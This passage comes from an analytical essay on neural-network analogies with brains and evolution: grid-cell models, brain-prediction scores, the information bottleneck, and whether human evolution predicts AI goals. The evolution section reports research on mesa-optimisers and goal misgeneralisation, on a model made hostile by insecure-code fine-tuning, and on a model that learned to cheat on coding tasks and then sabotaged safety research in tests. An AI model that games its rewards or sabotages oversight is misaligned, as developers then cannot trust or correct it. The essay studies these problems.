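(Σ λᵣ)² / Σ λᵣ²

where each λᵣ is the variance of the activity in one of its independent directions. Four directions with equal variance give a ratio of 4, but variances of 10, 1, 1 and 1 give only 1.6. Among networks that other researchers had compared with recordings from mice, those with higher ratios had higher published scores. Schaeffer and colleagues cautioned that this was not yet strong evidence. Two other groups then found the same relationship for vision in macaques and hearing in humans. It doesn't prove that variety causes the high scores, but it gives a rival explanation that a study should rule out.

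In *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (2023), Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, who defend the comparison with brains, used several models to predict the activity of 778 rat neurons. Their trained network did nearly as well as recordings from another rat. So did a control made of random patterns with the same averages and correlations as the real recordings but no other structure. The random patterns had an advantage, since the researchers matched them to the brain data, whereas the trained network had to reach similar statistics on its own. Even so, a score that high showed only that the network shared those statistics, not how it worked.

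The way an experimenter divides the data can also inflate a score. Suppose an experiment uses many passages of four sentences each, and half of the variance in a brain area's responses depends on which passage a sentence comes from, while the rest is noise. If the experimenter leaves out one sentence from each passage, a model that only identifies the passage can average the responses to the other three and reach a correlation of about 0.61. If the experimenter leaves out whole passages, the same model scores zero.

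### Predictions or experiments?

Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, want researchers to stop competing for the best predictions and to run controlled experiments that change one variable at a time. Two properties that occur together in ordinary photographs, such as an animal's shape and the texture of its coat, can each support good predictions. An experimenter can separate them by showing people and networks an image of a cat with an elephant's skin and comparing their answers. Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, agree that networks often match human accuracy by using different strategies, and show that this problem is getting worse as networks become larger and more accurate, but they expect better data and learning algorithms to fix it.

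A group that includes Martin Schrimpf, who helped create a widely used set of brain-prediction tests, replied that the critics offer no better model and avoid public benchmarks. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) see the high capacity of deep networks as an advantage, because a single framework can cover many psychological findings. These are good reasons to keep using networks as models, but they don't justify inferring a shared mechanism from a high score, because a flexible model is more likely to score well even if its mechanism is wrong.

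Recent work on language models has moved towards the experiments that critics asked for. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) compares networks trained on different data with the same objective, filling in hidden pieces of a sequence. Networks trained on protein sequences scored at most 0.03, while the weakest network trained on text scored 0.23, so the objective alone does not produce the match. But training only on proteins does not train a network to distinguish English sentences by meaning, so this control can't show which features of language matter.

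Computer code is a closer comparison, since it also has words, grammar and long-range structure. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (November 2026) compares five models trained on simple stories, 20 trained on four collections of code, and three with random weights. Most of its tests keep whole passages or stories together when dividing the data, which prevents the shortcut described above. The score is an average over all twelve layers, chosen in advance, which rules out picking the best layer after seeing the results. The paper attributes brain-like geometry to training on natural language rather than to abstraction learned from code. This causal claim about training is more informative than a high score for a single model. But the subtitle of *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (2026), "Prediction Scores Are Not Enough", still applies, because the comparison leaves open what the brain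 and the network compute with the features they share.

### Grid cells from a navigation task

Even a perfect match between a network and a brain would not show why the brain uses a particular representation. Different training objectives can lead to the same representation, and one objective can lead to many, as Schaeffer and colleagues point out. The fullest test of explaining a representation by the task it serves concerns grid cells, which are neurons with hexagonal firing maps. Neuroscientists have long suspected that these cells serve path integration, which is tracking one's position by adding up one's movements. If networks trained only for path integration developed grid cells, the task might explain why brains have them.

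Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, trained networks of 100 units to output a simulated animal's two coordinates from its speed and direction. Some units developed regular grids, and others responded to walls. The wall units appeared first, as the corresponding cells do in young rats. But in square arenas the grids tended to be rectangular, whereas those in rats are usually hexagonal, and grids appeared only when the networks were trained with both noise and a penalty on activity. They suggested checking whether rats raised in a single square enclosure have square grids, which would test a prediction that goes beyond the data they set out to match.

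The same year, *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents* (Banino, Barry and colleagues, 2018) trained a larger network to report its position through simulated place cells, each of which is active around one location. Of the 512 units in one layer, 129 passed a test for hexagonal patterns, and an average of about 23% passed when the network was retrained 100 times. The spacings of the patterns fell into clusters with ratios of about 1.5, close to those in rodents. The patterns again depended on an added feature, such as 50% dropout in that layer. Banino and colleagues nevertheless concluded that grid-like units emerge in "a generic network trained to path integrate".

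The test for hexagonal patterns was too easy. Sorscher and colleagues found that the units in this network scored no higher than smoothed random noise, which also produces blobs at fairly regular distances. Their own networks did much better when they required all activity to be non-negative and gave each simulated place cell an inhibitory surround, a ring around its preferred location where its activity falls below the baseline. Many units then developed highly regular hexagonal patterns.

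### Where did the hexagons come from?

The surround matters because it introduces a preferred spacing. Any map of activity over a room is a sum of waves with different wavelengths. Let k be 2π divided by the wavelength. For a place cell with a simple bell-shaped bump of width σ, the strength of each wave is proportional to exp(−σ²k²/2). This is greatest at k = 0, where there is no repetition at all. Subtracting a wider bump of equal volume gives

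S(k) = exp(−σ₁²k²/2) − exp(−σ₂²k²/2)

which is zero at k = 0 and close to zero again for large k, so it has a peak in between. With widths of 12 and 24 cm, the peak is at a wavelength of about 78 cm. Training favours units that capture the strongest waves in the target, so their patterns repeat at about that distance. Waves of this length can run in any direction, and Sorscher and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, non-negative activity favours three waves at 60 degrees to one another, which together form a hexagonal grid.

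Doubling both widths doubles the preferred wavelength, so the researcher's choice of target sets the spacing. To test how much such choices matter, Schaeffer and colleagues trained more than 11,000 networks, varying the design, the training algorithm and the way the network's output represented position. Most learned to path-integrate with an error below 10 cm. Few developed anything like grid cells, even though a network counted if just one unit scored high enough. Because the researchers chose which settings to try, the small fraction doesn't estimate how often grids arise in general. But they concentrated on settings that had produced grids before, which should have favoured the hypothesis they were testing.

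How the network reported position made the largest difference to whether grids appeared. Coordinates and simple bumps did not produce grids, but a particular form of bump with a surround did. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, earlier papers described this target as the difference between two bumps of equal height, but the code used a different formula that gives the bumps roughly equal volume. With equal heights, the wider bump has more volume, and the strongest component is again the one that does not repeat. Grids also disappeared when the place cells had varied sizes and several preferred locations, as real ones do, although the networks tracked position just as well. Nearly all the networks with grids had only one grid spacing, whereas an animal has several.

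Sorscher and colleagues replied in November 2022. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) answered them point by point in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*. According to the critics, the reply treated the complaint as one about fine-tuning and said that existing theory already predicted which networks would lack grids. The reply also presented new code in which simple bumps produced square grids, and showed that hexagons persisted when the bump's width varied from 11 to 13 cm.

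The critics found that the square grids depended on heavy dropout, a high learning rate and the choice of training algorithm, none of which the networks needed to track position. When they repeated their own test of widths from 8 to 20 cm with networks as large as those in the reply, the hexagons were again highly sensitive to width. They also said they had always objected to the papers' headlines crediting path integration for hexagons that the targets produce with or without it, rather than to fine-tuning as such.

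The two sides are closer on this central point than the tone of the exchange suggests. Sorscher and colleagues say that inhibitory surrounds are essential, and acknowledge that grid cells don't imply path integration, since an earlier model develops grid cells without it. The two sides still disagree about whether the surround is a plausible biological constraint. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) tested the theory's assumptions in *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* and concluded that grid cells in brains probably have a different origin from those in trained networks.

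### Which similarities count?

A match between a network and a brain is evidence of a shared cause only if researchers did not build it in and rival explanations would have made it less likely. The hexagons meet neither condition well. The training target fixes their spacing, and similar targets produce them in networks that receive no information about movement. If hexagons are equally likely with and without path integration, finding them does not change the odds of path integration. Li, Deng and Wang (2020), in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, report grid-like behaviour in networks trained on non-spatial tasks. They take this as evidence that grid codes are useful, but it also weakens any inference from grids to navigation.

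Other features of grid cells are more informative. Dorrell and Whittington review two decades of theory in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026). Grid cells form groups called modules, and within a module every cell's map is a shifted copy of the others, with the same spacing and orientation. This is an inefficient way to encode position alone, because all the cells in a module fail to distinguish the same places. But it makes path integration easy, because the active cell and the animal's next step determine which cell should fire next, wherever the animal is.

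| Feature of real grid cells | Models that only encode position | Models that also path-integrate |
|---|---|---|
| Hexagonal maps | Yes, with suitable objectives | Yes, with suitable objectives |
| Same orientation within a module | No, two groups about 30° apart | Yes |
| Several modules | Not with realistic structure | Yes, with certain objectives |
| Cells that combine a grid with a direction of movement | No | Not in trained networks |

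The second row is the best evidence in these models that path integration shapes grid cells, because adding the task changes the result. The third row requires an objective that stops rewarding the network for separating places it already distinguishes well. Dorrell and Whittington know of only two models that produce several realistic modules with such an objective, their own and one from Schaeffer's group. The Schaeffer group's model has no place-cell targets, so it avoids the main objection to the earlier work. But its designers knew what grid cells look like when they chose its objectives, so a confirmed prediction about something nobody had yet recorded would be more convincing.

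The last row shows that two systems can share a pattern and still work differently. In the brain, cells that combine a grid with a direction appear to move the activity along as the animal moves. This account comes from the attractor models whose torus experimenters found in 2022, and measured connections fit it. Standard trained networks instead seem to rely on units with striped maps, each tracking movement along one direction. Removing the most grid-like units badly impaired navigation in Sorscher and colleagues' networks, but Dorrell and Whittington cite two other studies in which networks could path-integrate without their grid cells.

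Experiments on animals provide more direct evidence of what grid cells do. In mice, deleting a type of receptor in and around the grid-cell region disrupted grid cells, left other spatial cells intact and impaired path integration. Dorrell and Whittington call the behavioural evidence specific and strong, while Sorscher and colleagues, citing the same experiment, stress how hard it is to disturb grid cells alone. A more selective intervention, unlike training more networks, would help settle that disagreement.

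## Is natural selection evidence about how trained AI systems turn out?

Some researchers compare natural selection with the training of a neural network. Both processes repeatedly change a system and favour changes that score well. People who worry about advanced AI point out that selection favoured reproduction yet produced humans, who mostly want other things. They argue that training a network to lower its loss might likewise produce a system that wants something its developers did not intend.

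### Selection as Bayes' theorem

The comparison has an exact part. Suppose that type i makes up a share xᵢ of a population and leaves wᵢ offspring on average, which is its fitness. One generation later its share is

xᵢ′ = xᵢwᵢ / w̄

where w̄ is the mean fitness of the population. This is the replicator equation. Bayes' theorem has the same form: the new probability of a hypothesis is its old probability, multiplied by the probability it gave to the evidence and divided by the overall probability of the evidence. Harper (2009), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, set out the match, and Cosma Shalizi found it independently in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009).

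Suppose 20% of a population is type A, whose members leave three offspring each, and the rest is type B, whose members leave one. Mean fitness is 1.4, so A's share rises to 0.2 × 3/1.4 ≈ 0.43 in the next generation. Bayes' rule gives the same result for a hypothesis with a prior probability of 0.2, after evidence that is three times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. The odds on A triple every generation, from 1:4 to 3:4, 9:4 and 27:4, so A makes up about 87% of the population after three generations.

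Bayes' theorem is simpler than the replicator equation, as Harper and Shalizi both note, because in the replicator equation a type's fitness can depend on how common the other types are. Iacovacci (2026), in *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference*, adds that the identity between them holds only for pure selection in an infinite population. Mutation can create new types, whereas a hypothesis with probability zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. If one in ten of A's offspring mutates into B, A's share after one generation is 0.39 instead of 0.43. Many other systems also obey the replicator equation, including some that don't learn, such as two savings accounts with different interest rates, if x is each account's share of the total.

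The equation has no term for what members of a type want. Suppose type A contains people who deliberately try to have descendants and people who simply enjoy food and sex, and each person in both groups leaves three offspring. Selection multiplies the ratio between the two groups by 3/3 in every generation, so the ratio never changes. If contraception then becomes available, the groups will behave very differently, but we can't use the equation to work out which group the population consists of, because that depends on which types arose in the first place.

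A second formal link connects selection with gradient descent. Let a parent with weights θ have offspring whose weights differ from θ by small random amounts, with variance σ² in every direction. If the offspring survive in proportion to exp(−L), where L is the loss, the average change among the survivors is approximately

−σ²∇L

This is one step of gradient descent with learning rate σ². The calculation leaves out sexual reproduction, and it describes only how the weights move on average, so we can't infer anything about goals from it either.

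### The argument from fitness to goals

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches through options for those that score well on an objective it represents internally. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but does no searching, so it is not an optimiser. A training algorithm is an optimiser because it searches for weights that score well on the training objective. If the network it finds is also an optimiser, the paper calls it a mesa-optimiser, and its objective can differ from the one used in training.

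In their toy example, an agent learns to reach the doors in a set of mazes where every door happens to be red. Reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same reward in those mazes, much as the two groups within type A leave the same number of offspring. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, the two objectives would lead the agent to different places.

Hubinger and colleagues use humans as their biological example. Human brains plan and pursue goals, but few people care how common their genes are in the population, and some decide not to have children. They call this an "evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)" and don't expect it to survive close scrutiny.

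Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem*, uses the same case to support a stronger prediction. He expects some AI system to become competent far outside the situations it was trained in, and expects the good behaviour it learned in training to break down at the same time, which he calls the sharp left turn. He points out that when humans became able to reason about genetic fitness, they did not start eating and having sex for its sake, but instead invented condoms. He also argues, without relying on evolution, that a system can learn the same lessons about thinking accurately from many different tasks, but nothing pulls its goals as strongly towards the ones its developers prefer.

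Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the comparison in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Robin Hanson paraphrases them as arguing that knowing how selection or training shaped a mind is little help in predicting what it will want in new circumstances. Someone who knew only how selection had shaped our ancestors, for instance, would have struggled to foresee a taste for ice cream.

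### What corresponds to the weights?

The argument puts the genome in the place of the weights. Critics have proposed other mappings, which suggest different conclusions.

| In AI training | Evolution of a species | Learning in one lifetime | Selective breeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Genome | Connections in a brain | Genome |
| Gradient descent | Natural selection | Changes to those connections | A breeder's choices |
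| Low loss or high reward | Reproductive fitness | Pleasure, relief from pain, correct predictions | Traits the breeder wants |
| Trained system | Humans | One adult | Dogs |
| What happened | Few people aim at genetic fitness | People mostly value things they have found rewarding | Most dogs are gentle with people |
| What it suggests for AI | Goals may have little to do with the loss | Goals will resemble what training rewarded | Developers can get much of the behaviour they select for |

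The match is imperfect even in the column on lifetime learning. Most people would refuse to press a button that gave them endless pleasure but killed their family, even though pressing it would produce a great deal of reward in the brain.

It is easy to go from selection acting on genes to what adults want and leave out the learning in between. A genome has no goals, and an adult's goals are in a brain that has been learning for decades. One way to include that learning is to compare the genome with the program that runs the training, and natural selection with the developers who write the program. On this version of the analogy, even a carefully designed reward can lead to goals its designers did not foresee, particularly if the system goes on learning for a long time in new conditions.

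In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich use the analogy with breeding against a different argument. Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that competition between AI systems will itself amount to natural selection and favour selfish systems. Boudry and Friederich reply that selection by people with foresight is more like domestication, which can favour docility. They agree that AI systems that reproduced without human supervision could be very dangerous. This dispute is about which systems get copied, so it doesn't settle what goals training gives any one system.

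Fitness is also harder to match with the loss than it looks. Jacob Cannell argues in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* that evolution succeeded, because human genes now exist in enormous numbers. But the replicator equation contains only relative fitness. Multiplying every type's fitness by ten leaves each type's share of the population unchanged, so the growth of the whole human population has no effect on these shares. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* makes the related point that an organism could easily carry extra copies of its genome in every cell, but this would not make it fitter, because selection acts on heritable variants that compete with one another. Cannell's count may still be the better guide for developers, who care about results rather than shares, but it measures something that selection within the species did not act on.

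### Pope's objections

Quintin Pope objects in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023) that the human case had causes that AI training lacks. Selection changes genes, and genes set up the brain's learning rules and rewards. The brain then learns from experience. In most species, nearly all of what it learned is lost when the animal dies, but humans pass some of it on through culture.

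Pope estimates that a brain makes at least two updates per second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one. Even if culture preserves only one ten-thousandth of what each generation learns, it advances about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution. These figures are rough guesses, but they show how human abilities could have jumped even if learning systems don't generally do so. AI developers spend most of their computing power on a few large training runs, rather than training a learner for billions of steps and deleting it before each small design change, so there is no similar amount of lost learning that a model could start to retain.

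Pope has a separate objection to the conclusion about goals. Soares compares humans to a system trained in one environment and then used in another, but a person born today learns from today's surroundings from the start. In Pope's terms, ancestral and modern humans are different training runs, so it is no surprise that different data produced different behaviour.

Selection also could not make people want genetic fitness, because it acts only on variants that exist, and no early human had the concept. Hubinger and colleagues point out that early humans could not infer from their senses that DNA exists, so they would have needed an inborn model of it. Language models, by contrast, are trained on text about their developers' aims and can describe those aims in detail. A model can represent an aim without adopting it, but training can at least act on a concept the model already has.

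Defenders of the analogy reply that Pope's point about training runs is not very reassuring, because if values depend heavily on each run's data and conditions, developers who keep changing both should expect surprises. They add that humans created many of their own new circumstances, including contraception, and that an AI system that makes discoveries could do the same. Pope's supporters answer that developers can inspect and correct a model throughout, which no one did for humans. How much this helps depends on whether people can still judge what the system is doing.

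### How much should the human case change anyone's mind?

Let G be the claim that training processes generally produce systems whose goals differ from what the process rewards. Suppose G starts with a probability of 0.5 and that, if G is true, humans were certain to turn out as they did. How much the human case raises the probability of G then depends on how likely the human outcome was if G is false.

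| Probability of the human outcome if G is false | Probability of G afterwards |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.50 |

Pope's explanation implies a value close to 1, which would make the human case almost worthless as evidence for G. It still counts for something, because people would have found it reassuring if humans had turned out to pursue genetic fitness deliberately, but the effect is small if that outcome was always unlikely. If the outcome had a probability of 0.02 and would have lowered the probability of G from 0.50 to 0.05, its absence raises the probability of G only to 0.51. A low probability for that outcome seems reasonable, since no early human could have had genetic fitness as a goal.

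Human evolution proves that a process which rewards one thing can produce agents that pursue another. It is very weak evidence about how often this happens, since it is a single case and the answer depends on how evolution is mapped onto training. It is even weaker evidence about whether goals and abilities will suddenly diverge, because culture can explain the sudden rise in human abilities.

Both sides also cite the differences between selection and gradient descent, so those differences don't settle the matter. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that because the human genome holds only about 750 megabytes, genes that made people genuinely friendly were a simpler way to make them seem friendly than full instructions for faking it. Gradient descent adjusts every weight directly and can store far more patterns, so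 a network may learn to sound kind without being kind. Optimists cite the same direct control over the weights as a reason to think developers can remove bad behaviour more precisely than selection could. Researchers can investigate which of these happens by studying networks rather than evolution.

### What trained models show

In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues published an experiment much like the example of the red doors. They trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent usually ran to the end and ignored it. The agent failed less often when they varied the coin's position in some of the training levels. The experiment shows that the possibility raised by the human case also exists in trained AI systems, and it identifies a cause that developers can change. It does not show that the agent had an internal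 objective, since a simple habit of running right would produce the same behaviour.

Language models have produced less expected results. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model further on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave hostile or harmful answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The effect did not appear when the requests in the training examples said that the insecure code was for a security class. Later that year, researchers at Anthropic reported that a model which learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to sabotage safety research in tests. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable prevented most of the broader misbehavior.

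These results support the worry that training can produce behaviour nobody asked for. But the theory of natural selection does not predict that a sentence about the purpose of some code would make such a difference. The results also show that the outcome depends on details that developers control, so a single failure rate taken from human history would be of little use.

Soares wrote in advance that good answers to moral questions from current models would not reassure him, because his prediction concerns much more capable systems. Researchers can test part of that prediction by training models of increasing ability on the same data and rewards, then putting each one in situations where the intended goal and its likely substitutes lead to different actions. If Soares is right, the more capable models should pursue the wrong goal more often, or do so more competently.

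## Which tests separate an explanation from a redescription?

A redescription fits whatever a network does. An explanation excludes some results, so researchers can look for those results and find out whether it is wrong. Six checks help with this:

1. Fix the mapping before looking at the result. This means writing down what corresponds to what, how to measure it, and which findings would count against the claim. People who choose afterwards can usually find a match, as with brains and the cosmic web. Bi and colleagues list findings that would have defeated their claim about grokking, such as crossings that drift with size.
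2. List the differences that could break the inference. A difference matters if the argument relies on the feature that differs, as an inference from pipes to wires relies on drag at the wall.
3. Derive a quantity that played no part in building the mapping. Hopfield's network passes this check because nobody put the figure of 0.138 patterns per unit into it.
4. Run the same analysis on a system known to lack the property. If independent random units also produce power-law avalanches, then finding such avalanches in a brain is weak evidence of criticality.
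5. Compare a rival explanation that has equal freedom. An account with more adjustable parts will usually fit better, whether or not it is true.
6. Change the supposed cause and see whether the effect follows. Two things that occur together in training may both result from a third.

The first two checks need no experiment. The last is usually the most informative, and it is easy to run on small networks because a researcher can change one setting and train again. The information-bottleneck theory of deep learning is a good example because there is evidence on all six checks.

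### Learning as forgetting

In 2015 Naftali Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky proposed that each layer of a good network keeps what it needs to predict the label and discards the rest of the input. They measured what a layer keeps by its mutual information with the input,

I(X;Z) = H(X) − H(X|Z)

where X is the input and Z the layer's activity. H(X) is the uncertainty about the input, in bits, and H(X|Z) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who sees only the layer. Suppose there are eight equally likely inputs, four with each of two labels. A layer that responds differently to every input keeps 3 bits about the input and 1 bit about the label Y. A layer with one response per label keeps 1 bit about each, so it has lost nothing that matters. The theory's ideal layer minimises

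I(X;Z) − βI(Z;Y)

where β sets how much information about the label is worth.

In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) estimated how much information each layer of a small network held about the input and the label during training. The networks labelled 4,096 patterns of 12 binary inputs and used tanh units, whose output levels off at −1 and +1. To estimate the information, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided this range into 30 equal bins and treated all outputs in a bin as identical. The layers gained information about the label for a few hundred epochs. The estimated information about the input then fell for thousands more, a stage they called compression.

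Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby based their explanation on the physics of diffusion. Early in training, gradients from different batches mostly agree, and the weights drift towards lower error. After about 350 epochs, the differences between batches dominate, and the weights wander like particles in a fluid. They argued that this noise makes the weights as random as the training error allows, which minimises the layers' information about the input. They believed that this compression largely explained the absence of overfitting in deep learning.

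They also derived a testable consequence. In simple diffusion, the time required grows exponentially with the amount of compression. In arbitrary units, compressing by 6 in one layer would take e⁶ ≈ 400 steps, but six layers that each compress by 1 would take 6e ≈ 16. Networks with six hidden layers captured all the information about the label within 400 epochs, while those with one hidden layer had not done so after 10,000. The direction of this result agrees with the theory, but they did not test the predicted ratio. The deeper networks also had more weights, which alone may explain their speed.

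### What did the bins measure?

A reversible transformation leaves mutual information unchanged. A tanh unit never gives two different sums the same output, so almost any setting of the weights gives every input its own pattern of activity. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues point out in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) that the true information about 4,096 equally likely inputs therefore stays at 12 bits throughout training. If the inputs vary continuously, it is infinite. The reported fall must have come from the estimate. When they made the bins very small, the curves became flat at 12 bits.

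This works as a known-answer control, because a method that finds a fall in a quantity that cannot change is measuring something else. Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, an update of a 2018 conference paper, use a single unit to show what. Its input x follows a bell curve with variance 1, and its output is tanh(wx). With 30 bins, the estimates for three weights are:

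| Weight w | Where the outputs fall | Estimated information | True information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | A few bins near zero | 2.6 bits | Infinite |
| 1 | Spread over all the bins | 4.9 bits | Infinite |
| 100 | Almost all in the two end bins | 1.2 bits | Infinite |

Weights usually grow during training, so the estimate rises and then falls without any noise or forgetting. For a ReLU, which has no upper limit, the estimate keeps rising if the bins stay the same width.

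The networks in these experiments contained no bins, and Saxe and colleagues describe linear networks that compute the same function, and so generalise identically, but have different information values. Saxe and colleagues allow that a binned measure might still be informative, and bins could capture something useful if later layers cannot use very fine differences.

Goldfeld and colleagues made the quantity meaningful in a better way, by adding real noise to the units during training and use. In a network that reads handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 raised the average number of errors only from 50 to 51 in 10,000. With the noise, information about the input is finite, and in some of their experiments it did rise and then fall. It fell when the activities for inputs with the same label moved so close together that the noise made them hard to tell apart. The binned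 estimate also tracked this clustering in networks without noise. The 2017 experiment had therefore detected a real change in the geometry of the layers, not a loss of information.

### Changing the supposed causes

Saxe and colleagues reproduced the original result with the original code. When they replaced the tanh units with ReLUs, the compression phase disappeared from the hidden layers. It was also absent in larger ReLU networks trained on handwritten digits, where they used a different estimator. When they removed the noise by computing each gradient from the whole training set, the tanh networks compressed much as before, so random batches were not the cause. The change from consistent to noisy gradients also occurred in networks that did not compress.

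The argument from diffusion also has a gap, which is easy to miss because two different quantities are both called entropy. The first measures how widely noise spreads the weights over possible networks, one for each training run. The second, H(X|Z), measures uncertainty about the input to a single network. Saxe and colleagues point out that maximizing the first gives no general reason to expect the second to increase.

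The third claim was that compression produces generalisation. If it did, the two should occur together, but Saxe and colleagues found every combination:

| | Generalised well | Overfitted |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed | Tanh network with most of the data | Tanh network with 30% of the data |
| Did not compress | ReLU network; some linear networks | Linear network with as many examples as inputs |

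Goldfeld and colleagues also found that compression and generalization can separate within one network design. A tanh network reached 97% accuracy on new data, but its loss on those data began to rise at about epoch 3,200 while two of its layers were still compressing. When they added a penalty that kept the units from saturating, compression almost vanished and accuracy was 98%. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had already reported that compression removed information about the label in networks trained on only 5% of the patterns, and they attributed most of the overfitting in those networks to the compression phase.

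Saturating units don't fully explain the compression either. Goldfeld and colleagues saw compression in a linear network, where clusters formed without saturation. Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, adjusted the bins to the network's activity and found compression with several kinds of unit. The compression varied widely with the starting weights, and only compression in the last layer correlated positively with generalisation.

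Networks can also discard irrelevant input without a separate phase. Saxe and colleagues trained a linear network on 30 useful inputs and 70 useless ones. The network eventually lost information about the useless inputs, but it did so while learning from the useful ones, and its total information about the input did not fall. This result is consistent with the theory's claim that a network has to ignore noise, but not with its two-phase account.

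### Tishby's reply and an exact measurement

During the public review of the paper by Saxe and colleagues, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby wrote that their critics "don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly" and gave an example of a ReLU network that showed both phases (recounted in Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen, *Information Bottleneck*, 2022). Saxe and colleagues tried two more estimators and still found no such phases. In 2019 Morteza Noshad and colleagues tested the ReLU example with a new estimator and found them.

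Tishby was right that the choice of estimator mattered, but that weakens the original result as much as it weakens the criticism. If the phases appear with one reasonable estimator and not with another, neither plot is enough to establish what the network is doing.

Lorenzen and colleagues trained networks whose units could take only 256 values, so they could compute the information exactly instead of estimating it. The output layer compressed in every experiment. The last hidden layer also compressed in networks with tanh units, but no hidden layer did in ReLU networks on the original task. On handwritten digits, they found slight compression in a ReLU network that narrowed to two units, but its accuracy was only about 90%. Wider networks exceeded 95% and lost almost no information before the output. These exact measurements show that compression is not purely an artefact of binning and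 that networks can perform well without it in their hidden layers. Lorenzen and colleagues say they had hoped to resolve the controversy but could not.

Geiger had reached a similar view by surveying the literature in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020). Of the survey's 20 entries, 6 report compression, 5 report none and 9 are mixed. Geiger found the evidence against a causal link between compression and generalisation more convincing than the evidence for one. Shwartz-Ziv and Yann LeCun also call the results on compression inconsistent in their 2023 review, *To Compress or Not to Compress*.

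### What remains of the theory

The original three claims have failed as general statements about deep networks, but researchers are still studying whether some kind of compression helps networks generalise. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in the classical criterion, which treats the layer as fixed in advance. Suppose a layer memorises a table of training examples and outputs each one's label. With two equally common labels, it keeps only 1 bit about each training input, which is ideal compression, yet it has learned nothing about new inputs.

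Kenji Kawaguchi and colleagues fixed this in 2023 by adding a second term, which measures how much the learned layers depend on the training set. They proved that generalisation error is low when both terms are small enough. The second term is large for the memorising layer. The theorem doesn't rule out good generalisation when the terms are large, so it doesn't conflict with the experiments of Saxe and colleagues.

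Other researchers have changed what they measure. *PAC-Bayes Information Bottleneck* (2021) tracks the information that the weights contain about the training set, and reports that it rises and then falls with linear, tanh, ReLU and sigmoid units. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) uses a definition based on synergy, the extra predictive power of inputs taken together, and finds compression where the standard measure shows none. A new definition may well be better, but researchers who adopt one after the old one failed are free to choose one that restores the two phases. Finding those phases again is therefore weak evidence until the new measure predicts something else.

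Yang and colleagues propose a measure that needs only the training data. They train a network on successive blocks of examples, add up its error on the labels in each next block, and subtract the final network's error on the same labels. On two sets of photographs, the measure had a correlation above 0.9 with the gap between training and test error. This makes it useful for predicting generalisation, but it does less to explain it. Each block is new data when the network predicts its labels, so a network that generalises poorly from the early blocks will score badly almost by definition.

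*Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) reports the same two phases in a language model with 7 billion weights, which first gained information about its input and then slowly compressed it. Smaller models struggled to compress late in training. Across six families of models, those closer to the theory's ideal tended to score better on benchmarks. The paper's estimator compares the direction of each activity pattern with a set of random directions, so it may be measuring clustering, as the bins did. Closeness to the ideal and benchmark scores are also only correlated, and better data or longer training could improve both. A stronger test would be to train pairs of models on the same data, penalize compression in one model of each pair, and compare their scores.

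### A chip with known workings

The tanh networks provided a known answer by luck, because their information could not change. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording deliberately set up a test with a known answer for neuroscience. They simulated the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers and game consoles, and treated three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as its behaviours. They then analysed the chip with methods that neuroscientists use on brains. Engineers know exactly how this chip works, so Jonas and Kording could check the methods' results against the truth.

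Jonas and Kording removed each of 3,510 transistors in turn from a simulated microprocessor that ran three video games. Removing any of 1,565 had no effect on the games, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three. The other 385 affected only one or two games. The transistors perform small steps of arithmetic and control, and one game may rely on a step that another doesn't use, so a transistor can be necessary only for Donkey Kong without being specialised for it. A researcher who saw the same result in a brain might conclude that the part was specialised for the game.

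Other methods gave similar results. The activity of some transistors varied with the brightness of the latest pixel, much as a visual neuron's does, though none had the function of representing brightness. Averaging activity over regions of the chip produced rhythms like those in brain recordings. A statistical method that breaks activity into a few components picked out real signals, including the clock that synchronizes the chip, but someone who did not already know the design would have struggled to tell which components mattered. The analyses found plenty of structure but fell far short of describing how the chip processes information.

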